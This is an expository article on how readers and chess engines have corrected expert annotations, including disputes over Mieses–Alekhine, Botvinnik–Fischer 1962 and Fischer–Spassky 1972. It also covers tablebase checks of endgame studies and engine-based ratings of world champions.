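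In *Alexander Aljechin vs Garry Kasparov*, published on the ChessBase news site, Karsten Müller (2003) admitted that he hoped Alekhine was right but could find no more than a draw for Black. He asked readers to look for a stronger attack. Their answers, which he published nine days later in *Our readers reply to Kasparov*, changed the assessment of his main line twice. Mark Weeks found a quiet pawn move, 28...h6, that gave Black good winning chances. Ian Olsen then found an improvement for White three moves earlier, in which White would decline a knight and move the king aside. After that, Müller doubted that Black could even draw.

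The analysts agreed that 22.Qxb7 doesn't lose, but they disagreed about whether it gives White an advantage. This doesn't make the queen sacrifice unsound. Another reader suggested that Black could have played 19...g5 instead of 19...Bf6, and Müller found this very interesting.

Alekhine's notes contain a more important error near the end of the game. Before White's 31st move the position was:

- White: king d1, queen f3, rook g1, bishop e3, pawns f4, g4 and h4
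- Black: king g8, rooks b2 and c8, bishop f6, pawns a7, b7, d3, f7, g6 and h7

Mieses played 31.g5 and lost quickly to 31...Rcc2. Alekhine wrote that 31.Rg2 was the only defence against this rook move and that it also lost, which would mean White was already beaten. Rybka's analysis confirmed that 31.Rg2 loses. But White has 31.Qe4, attacking the d3 pawn that keeps White's king off c2 and e2. If Black plays 31...Rcc2, White takes the pawn and the rook has to go back. If Black plays 31...Rb1+, White's king goes to d2, the rook returns to b2 with another check, and the moves repeat.

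Kingston left Rybka running overnight, and at a depth of 28 plies the score was still 0.00. He notes that this score usually means the engine has found a forced draw, such as a repetition. He doesn't rule out a win for Black, but writes that it would have to be very deeply hidden. Rybka found only one winning try for Black, 30...Be7, one move earlier. It scored that move at −0.64 but found no forced win.

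Sergey Sorokhtin, a construction manager from St Petersburg, had found 31.Qe4 years before Kingston's check. His letter, among the replies that Müller published in 2003, gives the move two exclamation marks and shows the same repetition. According to ChessBase's *Sorokhtin takes on Kasparov* (2004), he responded most energetically to Kasparov's invitation to send corrections to the book. Another reader recommended 31.Rg2 as a draw, which Rybka's analysis contradicts. That reader also pointed out that Alekhine could have mated in two with 33...Re2+ instead of playing 33...Bc3+.

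Paul Bailey, from Sheffield, objected that a sacrifice also works by making the opponent uncertain, and that you can't determine from a week of engine analysis whether it was justified in that sense. This is a fair defence of the sacrifice, and Mieses's retreat on move 22 supports it. But it doesn't defend Alekhine's notes, where he made claims about what would happen against other moves.

### Readers correct Kasparov

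The debate about Mieses–Alekhine was part of a larger effort. Kasparov had asked readers to check *My Great Predecessors* with their own computers, because top players were no longer the only ones who could find the truth about a position. In a conversation published by ChessBase, he said that readers of the Russian edition had flooded him with comments, and he promised corrections in the Spanish and Italian editions. In *Garry Kasparov's Great Predecessors*, he acknowledged that readers had found analytical mistakes and called this unsurprising in a work of such range.

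The first game to receive this treatment was one that the American Paul Morphy won against Henry Bird in London in 1858. Morphy sacrificed a rook with 17...Rxf2 and then moved his queen from one edge of the board to the other, from h3 to a3. Bird lost after moving his king to b2 on move 22. The critical defence is 22.Kc1, and Müller (2003), in *Analysing with Garry Kasparov*, collected what the authorities had said about it:

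| Analysts | Verdict after 22.Kc1 |
|---|---|
| Euwe and Nunn; Neistadt; Reinfeld and Soltis | Black has only a perpetual check |
| Karpov, with two Soviet masters | 22...a5 leads to an ending that either side can draw |
| Kasparov | 22...Bf5 gives Black a small advantage |
| Müller | 22...a5 appears to win, so the sacrifice was correct |

The annotators can't all be right, and a reader could know this without knowing who was wrong. Kasparov thought Morphy should have played the plain 17...Bg4 instead of sacrificing.

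The engines of 2003 did little to settle the matter. One reader ran Junior 8 on the end of Kasparov's main line and got 0.00, an equal position, where Kasparov saw an edge for Black. Another ran Chessmaster 8000 on the position after 22.Kc1, and its score in Black's favour rose from 0.19 to 1.76 over several hours, so the verdict depended on how long the engine ran.

Cyrille Viossat, a French amateur, complained that people were praising Kasparov for 22...Bf5, although Viossat had published the move in a letter to the magazine *New in Chess* in 1992. His friend Jean Jabbour had come up with it, and the two had worked without a computer. They claimed a win for Black, but Müller had found that White could force a draw by giving up a rook on g7. Viossat accepted this and added that computer users could miss such resources because the machine was searching for a win when White only needed a draw.

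Corrections were still arriving the following spring, when Müller published another selection of them in *Kasparov's 'Predecessors' under scrutiny* (2004).

### Replaying the classics

Twenty years after his enthusiastic review, Matthew Sadler returned to some of the same material with much stronger engines. In *Re-Engineering the Chess Classics*, Sadler and Giddins (2023) reappraise 35 games played between 1852 and 1998. They argue that the engines Kasparov had used were very good at finding tactics but gave little insight into strategy.

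Sadler and Giddins ran matches between engines from important positions in each game rather than relying on a score alone. If an annotator had condemned a move but the engine's score was only moderately worse after it, they let two engines, usually Stockfish and Dragon, play the position to the end, then did the same with the alternatives. If White kept winning from one position and Black kept drawing from another, the difference between the two moves probably mattered. The games also showed readers how the stronger side made progress or how the defender held on. Such matches can't prove a verdict, because both engines may overlook the same resource, and in many lines the book gives only one or two games.

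Their chapter on the sixth game of the 1960 world championship match shows what the method adds. Mikhail Tal, with Black, sacrificed a knight against Mikhail Botvinnik with 21...Nf4, and people have argued about the move ever since. The engine games suggest that it should have lost, but that the players made larger mistakes before and after it:

| Move played | Better move | What the engine games indicate |
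|---|---|---|
| 17...Rc4 | 17...a6 | The rook move gives White a decisive advantage |
| 19.Kh2 | 19.a3 | White misses a much simpler win |
| 21...Nf4 | none that saves Black | White can still win, but only with precise moves |
| 23.Bd2 | 23.a3 | Black can now draw |
| 23...Qxb2 | 23...Be5 | White is winning again |
| 25.Rxb2 | 25.Bxf3 | Black is winning |

The most important discovery is the pawn move a3, which Botvinnik could have played on move 18, 19 or 23. On the earlier occasions it attacks Black's queen on b4 and drives it to b3, because Black's rook on c4 blocks one of the queen's escape routes. White then prepares to trap the queen by bringing a bishop through f3 to d1. Sadler and Giddins conclude that Tal was most vulnerable while preparing his attack, before the much-discussed sacrifice.

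The human analysis held up well. Tal had written that arguing about the soundness of 21...Nf4 was beside the point, since every other move was bad, and that if it failed, his 17th move deserved the question mark. The engine games support him on both counts. Most of the games that began with 21...Nf6, the engines' own preference, also ended in wins for White. The engines also confirmed the analysis of grandmaster Salo Flohr, who pointed out within days that 25.Bxf3 would have won because of a bishop move to e4 two moves later, where both players had seen only a repetition.

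Botvinnik's assistant, Grigory Goldberg, correctly said that 23.a3 would have won, but his reasoning was wrong. After 23...Qb3 24.Bxa7 Be5, his criticism of Tal's play rested on 25.Bf3, which allows 25...Ra8, trapping White's bishop on a7. Everyone who analysed the line, including Tal, had considered only 25...b6. White wins with 25.f3 b6 26.a4. Sadler and Giddins remark that 25.f3 looks disgusting, but it gives the a7 bishop squares to retreat to once the a-pawn has advanced far enough to open its way out.

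Newer engines have also downgraded admired moves. Annotators sometimes give two exclamation marks to Max Euwe's 22...Rh8 from his game against Efim Geller at Zurich in 1953, but Levin reports in *5 Chess Brilliancies That Stockfish Hates* that the move could have thrown away the win.

### Fischer and Spassky in Reykjavik

The 1972 world championship match between Fischer and Boris Spassky received more analysis than perhaps any other, yet Karolyi, in *Fischer – Spassky 1972* (2022), found a basic win that every commentator had missed. In the 14th game, Fischer put his bishop on f4 on move 20. Spassky replied with 20...Qf6, which Soviet commentators praised, but he could have attacked the bishop with 20...g5. If the bishop goes to e5, 21...g4 drives away the knight that defends it and wins a piece. If it goes to g3, Black plays 21...h5 and threatens to trap it. Karolyi gives several ways for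 Black to win from there. He doesn't say why everyone missed the idea, though he mentions that players in this kind of position rarely hunt a bishop with the pawns in front of their own king.

The first game of the match led to the opposite kind of correction, in which a notorious blunder turned out not to lose. The players had reached an ending with a bishop each and several pawns, and everyone expected a draw. Fischer then took a pawn with his bishop, 29...Bxh2, and Spassky trapped the bishop by moving a pawn to g3.

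Fischer's biographer Frank Brady called the move "an incredible blunder", according to ChessBase's *Fischer vs Spassky*. Kasparov called it a simple blunder and thought Fischer had miscalculated. Fischer had probably planned to advance his h-pawn to h3 and bring the bishop out through g1 and f2, taking another pawn on the way. According to Doggers, in *Bobby Fischer Opens Match With Incredible Blunder*, the usual explanation is that he missed 35.Bd2, which keeps the bishop trapped after 32...h3 33.Kg4 Bg1 34.Kxh3 Bxf2. Grandmaster Ian Rogers thinks this line is just complicated enough for Fischer to have overlooked it, but Fischer's friend Vlastimil Hort was sure that Fischer had given up the bishop on purpose.

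Fischer got two pawns for the bishop and defended stubbornly. Analysts spent decades on the ending, and the grandmaster Jon Speelman gave it a chapter in a 1981 book. They generally concluded that 29...Bxh2 was a losing blunder, but that Spassky's 36.a4 gave Fischer a chance to escape. Kasparov and Jan Timman recommended 36.Kg4 instead.

CoachJKane's *Stockfish On The Classics* reports that Stockfish finds a draw against that move as well. In the main line, Black sets up a fortress and captures all but one of White's pawns, which leaves White just short of a win. Fischer could still have drawn with 39...e5, but he played 39...f5. Levin also identifies 39...f5 as the real mistake. Karolyi found numerous ways to hold the ending and places the losing move several moves after 29...Bxh2. Doggers reports that the grandmaster Rafael Leitão also concluded that 29...Bxh2 was not the losing move.

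This agreement is less impressive than it looks, because the later analysts all used engines and may have followed similar lines. Their main line also ends in a position they claim is a fortress, and a claim of that kind failed in Tiviakov–Korsunsky. But the analysts who thought 29...Bxh2 was losing had relied largely on 36.Kg4, and none of the later analysts found a way to repair that line.

29...Bxh2 doesn't deserve a question mark if moves are judged by whether they change the result with best play, but 39...f5 does. A coach would still be right to warn pupils against capturing on h2, because Fischer gave up an ending he could have drawn comfortably for one in which a single wrong pawn move lost.

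## How was the dispute over Botvinnik–Fischer, 1962, settled?

Ten years before Reykjavik, Fischer played Mikhail Botvinnik, then world champion, at the Chess Olympiad in Varna, Bulgaria. Fischer was 19 and had the black pieces. The game ended in a draw, and analysts disagreed for decades about whether he had thrown away a win, and on which move. After White's 41st move he was a pawn ahead:

- White: king g3, rook c3, bishop c2, pawns a2, f2 and h3
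- Black: king g5, rook d4, knight c5, pawns a7, b6, g6 and h7

Fischer exchanged his knight for the bishop with 41...Ne4+ 42.Bxe4 Rxe4. Play continued 43.Ra3 Re7 44.Rf3 Rc7 45.a4, and the officials adjourned the game. Fischer wrote down his next move, 45...Rc5, and sealed it in an envelope so that Botvinnik wouldn't know it during the break.

Most people expected Fischer to win, according to a New York Times column of 12 October 1962 that appears in Robert J. Fischer-Newspaper Archives' *The Gift of Chess* (2018). The Soviet team disagreed. In *My 60 Memorable Games* (1969), Fischer recalls that Botvinnik shrugged and answered "draw" when someone asked him about the position at breakfast. Fischer also overheard someone at the English table say that, according to the Russians, he could have won before the adjournment.

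The Soviet players had analysed overnight, and grandmaster Efim Geller had found a defensive plan. White gives up the a-pawn, takes the pawn on h7 and uses his own f- and h-pawns for counterplay. Each side took a pawn with 46.Rf7 Ra5 47.Rxh7 Rxa4. White then checked twice, and after 48.h4+ Kf5 49.Rf7+ Ke5 50.Rg7 Ra1 51.Kf3 the position was:

- White: king f3, rook g7, pawns f2 and h4
- Black: king e5, rook a1, pawns a7, b6 and g6

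Fischer played 51...b5, and Botvinnik replied 52.h5!, which Fischer admitted he had overlooked. If Black takes this pawn, White's rook checks on g5 and then captures the pawn on b5. Botvinnik won the b-pawn this way on move 55. Black then had only his a- and h-pawns, which are usually not enough to win, and the players agreed to a draw on move 68. Müller (2020), in *The old riddle of Botvinnik vs Fischer*, credits Geller with 52.h5, while Botvinnik, in his own notes, credits Geller with 47.Rxh7, an earlier step in the same plan.

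### Did 51...Kd4 win?

In his book, Fischer printed Botvinnik's notes with his own replies. He maintained that he was still winning on move 51 and should have played 51...Kd4. That move takes the king off the fifth row and leaves the pawn on b6 for the moment, so 52.h5 no longer wins a pawn.

In the magazine *Chess Life*, Botvinnik considered only 51...Kd5 and thought that White could draw. Later, in a Russian yearbook, he examined 51...Kd4 and found that the first defence he tried failed. After 52.Rxg6 b5 53.h5 b4 54.Kg2 b3 55.h6 b2 56.h7, Black gives up his rook with 56...Rh1!, and after 57.Kxh1 the b-pawn promotes with check. "Was it really true that the adjourned position was lost? Was I mistaken?" he wrote. He then found that White could save a move by playing 54.h6 at once, and again concluded that the ending was a draw.

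Fischer took this analysis further. After 54...b3 55.Rg4+ Kc5 56.Rg5+, Botvinnik had moved Black's king to b4, which allows an immediate draw by 57.Rg7. Fischer moved it to c6 instead. From there it goes through b7 to the a-column and walks down to a3, with White's rook checking all the way. Both sides then promote a pawn. Botvinnik had independently reached the position with the two new queens and called it a draw, but Fischer continued 64...Qb3+ 65.Ke2 Qd1+ 66.Ke3 Rb1!!:

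- White: king e3, queen h8, rook h4, pawn f2
- Black: king a3, queen d1, rook b1, pawn a7

Fischer gave one more pair of moves, 67.Qf8+ Ka2, and wrote that White's king would have no shelter from "the coming avalanche of checks". He didn't say what the checks were, so after sixteen moves of analysis, his claim to a win depended on a prediction.

The prediction was wrong. Anatoly Kremenetsky continued the line one move further with 68.Qc5 and concluded that White draws. In 2020, a reader gave 68...Rb3+ 69.Kf4 Qd2+ 70.Kf5 as a way for White's king to escape. The young Garry Kasparov, then a pupil of Botvinnik, found a draw one move earlier with 67.Rc4!. After 67...Rb3+ 68.Rc3, White's queen on h8 protects the rook. Black can continue 68...Qe1+ 69.Kd3 Qf1+, when White must play 70.Kd2!, which draws after 70...Qxf2+ 71.Kd3. If White plays 70.Ke3, Black has 70...Qh3+, and if White takes the queen,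 71...Rxc3+ wins White's queen.

The names attached to these two moves come from a comment by a reader, chessbibliophile, under Müller's article. Chessbibliophile dates Kremenetsky's analysis to the February 1977 issue of *Chess in the USSR* and writes that Kasparov was 13 when he found his move. The Russian grandmaster Igor Zaitsev (2007) confirms part of this in *Transformation of a system*, where he cites the same issue. He adds that Kremenetsky, an international master, worked at a scientific institute with Botvinnik, who had asked him to write the article. Zaitsev doesn't say who found which move. Kasparov turned 14 in April 1977, so if the comment is right, he found his move between ten months before the article and two months after it.

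Botvinnik had an interest in the result, but anyone with a board could check the moves. He also taught his pupils to check published analysis. Yudovich's *Garry Kasparov* reprints an account of a lesson in which Kasparov, then 13, defended a move by saying it had worked in an earlier game. Botvinnik told him to doubt everything and send in his own written analysis.

### The moves before the adjournment

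If 51...Kd4 only draws, Fischer must have lost the win earlier, unless he never had one. Botvinnik thought the mistake was 41...Ne4+. In his view, White had almost run out of safe moves. If White moved his king, Black could play his own king to h4 and bring his knight to f4 to take the pawn on h3. If White moved his rook, 42...Rc4 would decide the game. Black therefore only needed to force White to move one of them. Botvinnik gave 41...Rb4 42.a3 Rd4 43.f3 a5, after which White has no useful pawn moves left.

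Fischer agreed that keeping the knight would have won, but thought the rook ending was also winning, "if only by a hair's breadth". They disagreed about 43.Rc7, which both men considered better than Botvinnik's 43.Ra3. Botvinnik believed that this move would draw because the rook attacks the pawns on a7 and h7. Fischer pointed to 43...Ra4 44.Rxh7 Ra3+, which makes White block the check with 45.f3, and he thought it might matter that White's king could then no longer use that square.

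Kasparov later went further and wrote in *My Great Predecessors* that Black wins this line. Zaitsev's first analysis supported him, but then Zaitsev noticed that Geller's trick works here too. After 45...Rxa2 46.h4+ Kf5 47.Rf7+ Ke5 48.Rg7 Ra1 49.Kg2 b5, White plays 50.h5!, and if Black takes the pawn, White again checks on g5 and captures on b5.

By Zaitsev's count, six world champions had worked on the ending by 2007. Engine analysis had begun in 2000, when *The Innovated Art of Chess Analysis* (van Reek, Uiterwijk and van den Herik, 2000, ICGA Journal) used the game to test whether programs could choose between strategies. Fritz 6 calculated a counterattack perfectly, and Hiarcs 7.32 succeeded with a plan to restrict the opponent, but the programs didn't find a plan to consolidate. The article also claimed that Fischer could still have won at the adjournment by sealing 45...h5.

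### Müller's competition

On 21 May 2020 Müller asked ChessBase readers whether 41...Ne4+ was a mistake that turned a win into a draw, whether the rook ending was always drawn, and whether Fischer's 51...Kd4 was a winning move. He offered a signed copy of a chess program for the best answer.

Alberto Oggero, an amateur from Turin rated about 1800, was an engine enthusiast who had written his own analysis program and played in a tournament that allowed engine help. He first defended the exchange on move 41, arguing that a player who is ahead should generally simplify. The next day he accepted that the exchange had given up a theoretical win. He also said that 51...Kd4 draws and that Black could have won again after 43.Ra3.

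The hardest question, which Müller hadn't asked at first, was whether Black could still win on move 44 with 44...Kh6. He suspected so and asked a reader who had been running Stockfish to check. Müller (2020), in *Riddle solved*, announced on 25 May that readers had confirmed the win. First prize went to Charles Sullivan, a 71-year-old retired programmer from California. Müller made Oggero co-winner for being the first to send in a deeper analysis with the right conclusions. A third reader, Zoran Petronijevic, also sent in a convincing proof, but he received an honorary mention because he had won an earlier competition.

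| Move | Earlier opinion | Result with best play, according to the 2020 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| 41...Ne4+ | Botvinnik: lets White draw; Fischer: still wins | Win becomes a draw |
| 43.Ra3 | Botvinnik: "natural and bad" | Draw becomes a win for Black |
| 43...Re7 | Botvinnik: 43...a5 was perhaps better | Still a win, but much harder |
| 44...Rc7 | Botvinnik: ...Kh6 was the last chance | Win becomes a draw |
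| 45...Rc5 | New York Times: not the best move | Still a draw |
| 51...b5 | Fischer: throws away the win | Still a draw |

Botvinnik had criticised the first four moves without an engine, and Fischer printed the criticism in 1969. The remark Fischer overheard at breakfast was also correct. But strictly speaking, Fischer was wrong to give 51...b5 a question mark, because the position was a draw before and after the move.

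Botvinnik and Kasparov had both thought the admired reply, 52.h5, was the only move that draws, but Petronijevic found that 52.Rxg6 draws as well. Readers could have suspected this since 1977. Fischer had noted that 52.Rxg6 Kd4 leads to the same position as 51...Kd4 52.Rxg6 b5, so if one is a draw, the other must be too.

### What needed a machine

Botvinnik and Fischer had both thought that 44...Kh6 was Black's best chance, but nobody had shown that it wins. The king protects the pawn on h7, which White captured in the game, and then heads for the a- and b-pawns through g7, f6 and e6. Kevin Cotreau, another reader, gave the example 45.Rd3 Re5 46.a4 Rg5+ 47.Kf4 Ra5 48.Rd4 Kg7, after which White can't keep the king out. White has many other defences, and a proof has to cover all of them. The win with 43...a5, one move earlier, is far easier for an engine, and Cotreau's computer showed an advantage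 of more than five pawns almost immediately.

Tablebases were little help, because eleven pieces were on the board at the adjournment. In 2007 Zaitsev followed one side line down to rook and pawn against rook, where a tablebase confirmed that Black wins. The game itself did not get down to seven pieces until move 55, when the result was no longer in dispute. The analysts therefore had to rely on engine searches and decide for themselves which lines to examine more closely.

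Müller learned of the claim from 2000 about 45...h5 only on the day he announced the winners. He and Petronijevic each found that White draws with 46.h4+ Kh6 47.a5!!, which offers a pawn to break up Black's a- and b-pawns. Botvinnik had already named a5 as White's threat at the adjournment.

Cotreau believed that White could also hold with 47.Rf4, since Black's king didn't seem able to get across the board. Van Reek and his colleagues had claimed that 47...Rc5 wins against this, and Müller asked the other analysts about it. Petronijevic and Oggero both concluded that 47.Rf4 loses, but Müller wrote that the win was "really hard to prove". Sullivan ran Stockfish 11 overnight on 15 processor cores, and it put Black 5.99 pawns ahead. He said he couldn't give a complete analysis because so many lines led into one another, so he had Stockfish play Black against Leela Chess Zero, and Black won.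 The article from 2000 was right about 47.Rf4, but its claimed win fails because of 47.a5.

Two weeks later, Müller (2020) reported in *Problema solucionado* that Sullivan had also proved that Rudolf Spielmann could have drawn a famous rook ending against Akiba Rubinstein with 60.Rc1, a problem that challenged even modern engines.

The least secure verdict on Botvinnik–Fischer concerns 45...Kh6, the same king move played one turn later. Botvinnik called it the subtlest choice at the adjournment, but thought 46.Rd3 Rc5 47.h4 Ra5 48.Rd4 would hold. Zaitsev objected to 46...Rc5. Black's rook on c7 already protects the pawns on a7 and h7, so he wanted to leave it there and bring the king over with 46...Kg7. He thought this gave Black real winning chances, but called his article an invitation to further research.

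Müller judged the adjourned position a draw, which implies that Zaitsev's plan must fail. But when a reader ran Stockfish 11 on 45...Kh6 to a depth of 24 plies, it put Black 1.35 pawns ahead, a score compatible with either a win or a draw.

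## How often were the experts wrong?

The corrections described so far were published because someone found a mistake, and few people write an article about a note that turned out to be right. Estimating how often experts erred requires checking a whole collection and counting both the verdicts that held and those that failed. Researchers have come closest to this with endgame studies, which are composed positions where White should have only one way to reach a stated win or draw. The composer publishes the solution, and a tablebase can test it once few enough pieces remain.

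### Forty thousand endgame studies

Van der Heijden, Bleicher and Haworth (2010), in *Endgame Table Testing of Studies*, checked the third edition of van der Heijden's database of published studies. They looked up the true value of every position with six or fewer pieces in the main line of each solution. These positions should all be draws in a draw study and wins for White in a win study. When a value was wrong, van der Heijden usually compared the entry with the original publication or another reliable source. Some of the faults were transcription errors, where the database had the wrong move or goal.

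| | Draw studies | Win studies |
|---|---|---|
| Studies with at least one testable position | 15,387 | 24,669 |
| Studies with a wrong value | 1,503 | 1,479 |
| Transcription errors among them | 154 | 163 |
| Faulty studies that remain | 1,349 | 1,316 |
| Share of the studies tested | 8.8% | 5.3% |

The articles don't explain why draw studies did worse. Several examples from van der Heijden and colleagues are positional draws, in which White seems to hold by repeating moves but Black can break off the repetition and win.

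Some of the refutations are very short. In a study F. Amelung published in 1907, White has a king on h7 and bishops on f4 and g4, and Black has a king on e7 and a bishop on f8. Amelung's solution begins 1.Kg8, attacking the bishop, and continues 1...Ke8. But Black can play 1...Kd8 and give up the bishop. After 2.Kxf8 Black isn't in check and has no legal move, so the game is drawn by stalemate.

Both percentages are lower bounds. The tables covered only positions with six or fewer pieces, so they could not reveal a mistake in the first moves of a ten-piece study. In the database's fourth edition, which the same team tested next, 40% of the studies never got down to six pieces. The team also tested only the main lines. Haworth, van der Heijden and Bleicher explain in *The Data-mining of Studies Database HHdbIV* that they had no automatic way of telling whether a sideline position was meant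 to be won or drawn.

The check also missed second solutions. A study is faulty if White has two ways to win, but the position is still a win, so the table shows nothing wrong. A study by I. Borisenko won third prize in 2003 with a 16-move solution, although White can mate on move 14. Haworth and colleagues examined 234,634 main-line positions for alternatives and found that 64% had only one move that preserved the value. Many of the alternatives in the other 36% only waste time, which doesn't make a study faulty, so nobody yet knows how many more studies are faulty.

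The error rate for the fourth edition depends on whether we count studies or positions. In *Data-mining chess databases*, Bleicher, Haworth and van der Heijden (2010) found wrong values in 3,068 of 45,392 testable studies, or 6.8%, this time with some data-entry errors still included. The same check found them in only 3.7% of positions. A typical study contributed about eleven positions, and a faulty study had about six wrong positions, since a single oversight can affect several moves in a row.

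The rate also depends on the collection. Van der Heijden and colleagues mention a 2006 book in which 153 of 176 studies appear to be incorrect, and a recent tournament for composers in which the analyst Mario García refuted 8 of the 22 studies that had won awards. They chose these as bad examples, so they are weak evidence about studies in general.

Bleicher and colleagues applied the same tables to a database of 4.5 million games by players of all strengths. Of these, 266,236 reached a position with six or fewer pieces. In 87.5% of those games neither player changed the theoretical result from then on, and in about 12% at least one of them did. In the rest, one side already had only a king. Players also missed 1,914 mates in one. The result was often settled before the game got down to six pieces, so the high share of games in which it didn't change doesn't mean that players had mastered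 these endings.

### Alekhine's notes

The nearest thing to a count for annotated games is Kingston's check of Alekhine's notes in the New York 1924 book. Kingston found something to comment on in about two thirds of the 110 games, even though most of Alekhine's judgments held up. Both findings can be true because the notes to one game contain many separate claims. If each game had 30 claims, and each claim independently had a 3.6% chance of being wrong, about two thirds of the games would contain at least one error (1 − 0.964^30 ≈ 67%). With ten claims per game, the same two thirds would mean that about 10% of the claims were wrong. Kingston didn't count the claims, so the real error rate per claim is unknown.

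The two thirds also include games in which he only added a stronger or more interesting line. He lists only 16 games, about one in seven, whose notes contain what he calls howlers or comparable errors. He also singles out six games as examples of excellent annotation.

Kingston had checked other annotators in a similar way, and he ranks them:

- Botvinnik and Fischer were markedly more accurate than the rest.
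- Alekhine was about level with Emanuel Lasker, Euwe, Najdorf, Bronstein and Timman.
- Tartakower and Fine were definitely less accurate.

He gives no figures for this ranking, and the books behind it differ in ways that affect the number of errors. Fischer chose 60 of his own games, while Alekhine had to annotate a whole tournament, including many games between other players. Many of Alekhine's mistakes come near the end of a variation, so an annotator who stopped a few moves sooner would make fewer mistakes without having better judgment. Much of Alekhine's commentary was also about strategy, which Kingston thought engines were largely unable to judge. The ranking is a useful impression from an experienced reader, but small differences in it mean little.

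### Scoring the champions' moves

Other researchers examined the moves that champions played instead of the notes. In *Computer Analysis of Chess Champions*, Guid and Bratko compared the fourteen classical champions, from Wilhelm Steinitz to Vladimir Kramnik, by analysing more than 37,000 positions from 1,397 world championship match games. They had a modified version of Crafty, a free engine, search every position to 12 plies, or 13 in the endgame. They skipped the first eleven moves of each game because modern players know far more opening theory.

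Their main measure was the average loss per move:

mean loss = sum of (score of the engine's best move − score of the move played) / number of moves.

If the engine's best move scores +0.40 and the player's move scores +0.10, the loss is 0.30. Guid and Bratko left out moves where both scores were outside the range from −2 to +2 pawns, because a player who is winning easily often picks a safe move over the strongest one, and a player who is losing may try a trap. They counted a loss of more than one pawn as a blunder.

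| Champion | Mean loss per move, in pawns | Blunders, share of moves |
|---|---|---|
| Capablanca | 0.101 | 1.1% |
| Kramnik | 0.106 | 1.6% |
| Kasparov | 0.129 | 1.9% |
| Fischer | 0.138 | 2.6% |
| Alekhine | 0.140 | 2.3% |
| Botvinnik | 0.158 | 2.8% |
| Euwe | 0.178 | 4.1% |
| Steinitz | 0.230 | 5.4% |

How often players err in their moves is a poor guide to how often they err in their notes. Botvinnik and Fischer, the most accurate annotators on Kingston's list, ranked only twelfth and eighth of the fourteen by mean loss in their own play. An annotator can take days over a position and move the pieces around, while a player has a few minutes.

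José Raúl Capablanca ranked first, but he also had the easiest positions. Guid and Bratko measured a position's difficulty by how often, and by how much, the engine's choice of best move changed as it searched deeper. By this measure, Steinitz and Tal had the hardest positions. When Guid and Bratko estimated how all the players would have done in equally difficult positions, Kramnik came first.

### A judge weaker than the players

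Crafty was rated about 2620, below many of the champions it was used to evaluate. The computer scientist Søren Riis objected to this in a ChessBase review, *Computer analysis of world champions* (2006), arguing that the method only measured who played most like Crafty. He argued that if it were applied to engines, Crafty would come first, ahead of much stronger programs. In one of his examples, Kasparov beat Nigel Short in 2001 with a bishop move to h6 that may have been the only winning move. Crafty at 12 plies scored it more than two pawns below its own choice and didn't rank it among its twenty best moves.

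Guid and Bratko replied that a weak judge can still put players in the right order. Let p be the share of positions in which a player finds the best move, q the same share for the engine, and n the number of inferior moves in each position. If mistakes are independent and all inferior moves are equally tempting, the engine will credit the player with

p × q + (1 − p) × (1 − q) / n.

The first term covers positions where the player and the engine both find the best move, and the second covers those where they choose the same wrong one. With q at 70% and n at 10, players who are actually right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time appear to be right 63.3%, 56.6% and 49.9% of the time. This ranks them correctly, and the third player's score isn't inflated by being only as strong as the engine.

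This answers one part of the objection, but it also shows that the percentages can be far off. The best player in the example makes mistakes in 10% of positions but appears to make them in almost 37%. The argument also depends on the players' mistakes being independent of the engine's, which Riis doubted. Suppose another player is right 80% of the time, goes wrong only where the engine does, and chooses the same wrong moves. This player agrees with the engine in the 70% of positions where the engine is right, and in another 20% where both are wrong. The player would therefore score 90% and rank far ahead of the one who is really best.

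The champions' mistakes evidently didn't overlap with Crafty's that much. In *Using Heuristic-Search Based Engines for Estimating Human Skill at Chess*, Guid and Bratko repeated the analysis with Shredder and two versions of Rybka, all stronger than Crafty. Capablanca, Euwe and Steinitz stayed in the same order with every engine and at every depth. But Fischer did significantly better with Rybka 3, and Kasparov moved ahead of Karpov. So the rough ranking looks sound, but the order of champions with similar scores depends on the engine.

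The size of the losses depends on the engine too. Guid and Bratko had ten programs search one position from a 1914 game between Lasker and Capablanca to 12 plies, and the scores ranged from −0.35 to +0.20. They warned readers not to conclude from Kasparov's mean loss that Crafty would gain a pawn on him every eight moves. *Chess Performance Benchmarking*, a paper on rating players by engine analysis, says more generally that such averages measure a player's distance from the engine rather than errors.

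*Decisions and Performance Under Bounded Rationality* (Strittmatter, Sunde and Zegners, 2020) directly tested whether disagreeing with a weaker engine is a sign of bad play. It compared more than 100,000 moves by professionals with the choices of an engine of roughly human strength, and used a far stronger engine to judge both. Moves that differed from the weaker engine's choice weren't necessarily worse. When players moved quickly, they disagreed with that engine more often but performed better.

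### Ratings calculated from moves

Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at Buffalo, and Guy Haworth wanted to take account of the choices a player had. Failing to find the best move means little if four others are almost as good. For Regan and Haworth (2011), in *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, Rybka 3 therefore scored up to 50 moves in every position, to a depth of 13 plies. Their model describes a player with two numbers, s for sensitivity to small differences and c for consistency in avoiding poor moves. If a move is worse than the best one by δ, then

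y = exp(−(δ/s)^c) and p = p₀^(1/y),

where p₀ is the probability that the player chooses the best move and p the probability of the inferior one. The probabilities of all the moves must add up to 1. The gap δ is in pawns, but the model shrinks it when one side is well ahead or behind, because human players care less about small differences then.

Take a position with only two moves and a gap of 0.10. With the values that Regan and Haworth fitted, a player rated 2700 chooses the better move about 69% of the time, and one rated 1600 about 64%. One such decision says almost nothing about a player's strength, which is why the method needs thousands of moves. Over whole collections of games from 2006 to 2009 the differences are clear:

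| Players' rating | Moves that match the engine's first choice | Average error, in scaled pawns |
|---|---|---|
| 2700 | 56% | 0.056 |
| 2500 | 53% | 0.071 |
| 2200 | 48% | 0.092 |
| 1600 | 43% | 0.137 |

Some of the best players in the world disagreed with the engine's first choice 44% of the time. Not all of those moves were mistakes, and the small average error shows that most were only slightly worse than the engine's choice.

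Regan used the relation between error and rating to calculate ratings for players who lived before ratings existed. The formula in Regan (2012), in *Intrinsic Ratings Compendium*, is

rating = 3571 − 15,413 × expected average error on a fixed set of positions.

Steinitz's estimated rating for the 1886 match is 2352. For their 1927 match, Alekhine's is 2812 and Capablanca's is 2730, which agrees with the result, though the margins of error overlap. The margins are wide even for a long match. Fischer's estimated rating for Reykjavik is 2650, with a range from 2434 to 2867. In the 1984 match against Karpov, Kasparov's is 2487 for the first nine games and 3042 for the next twenty, and he can hardly have improved that much in a few weeks.

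Regan, Macieja and Haworth found in *Understanding Distributions of Chess Performances* that these ratings have risen steadily since the mid-nineteenth century. They add that the model may favour positional players, because it measures how players handle their own problems but not the problems they set their opponents.

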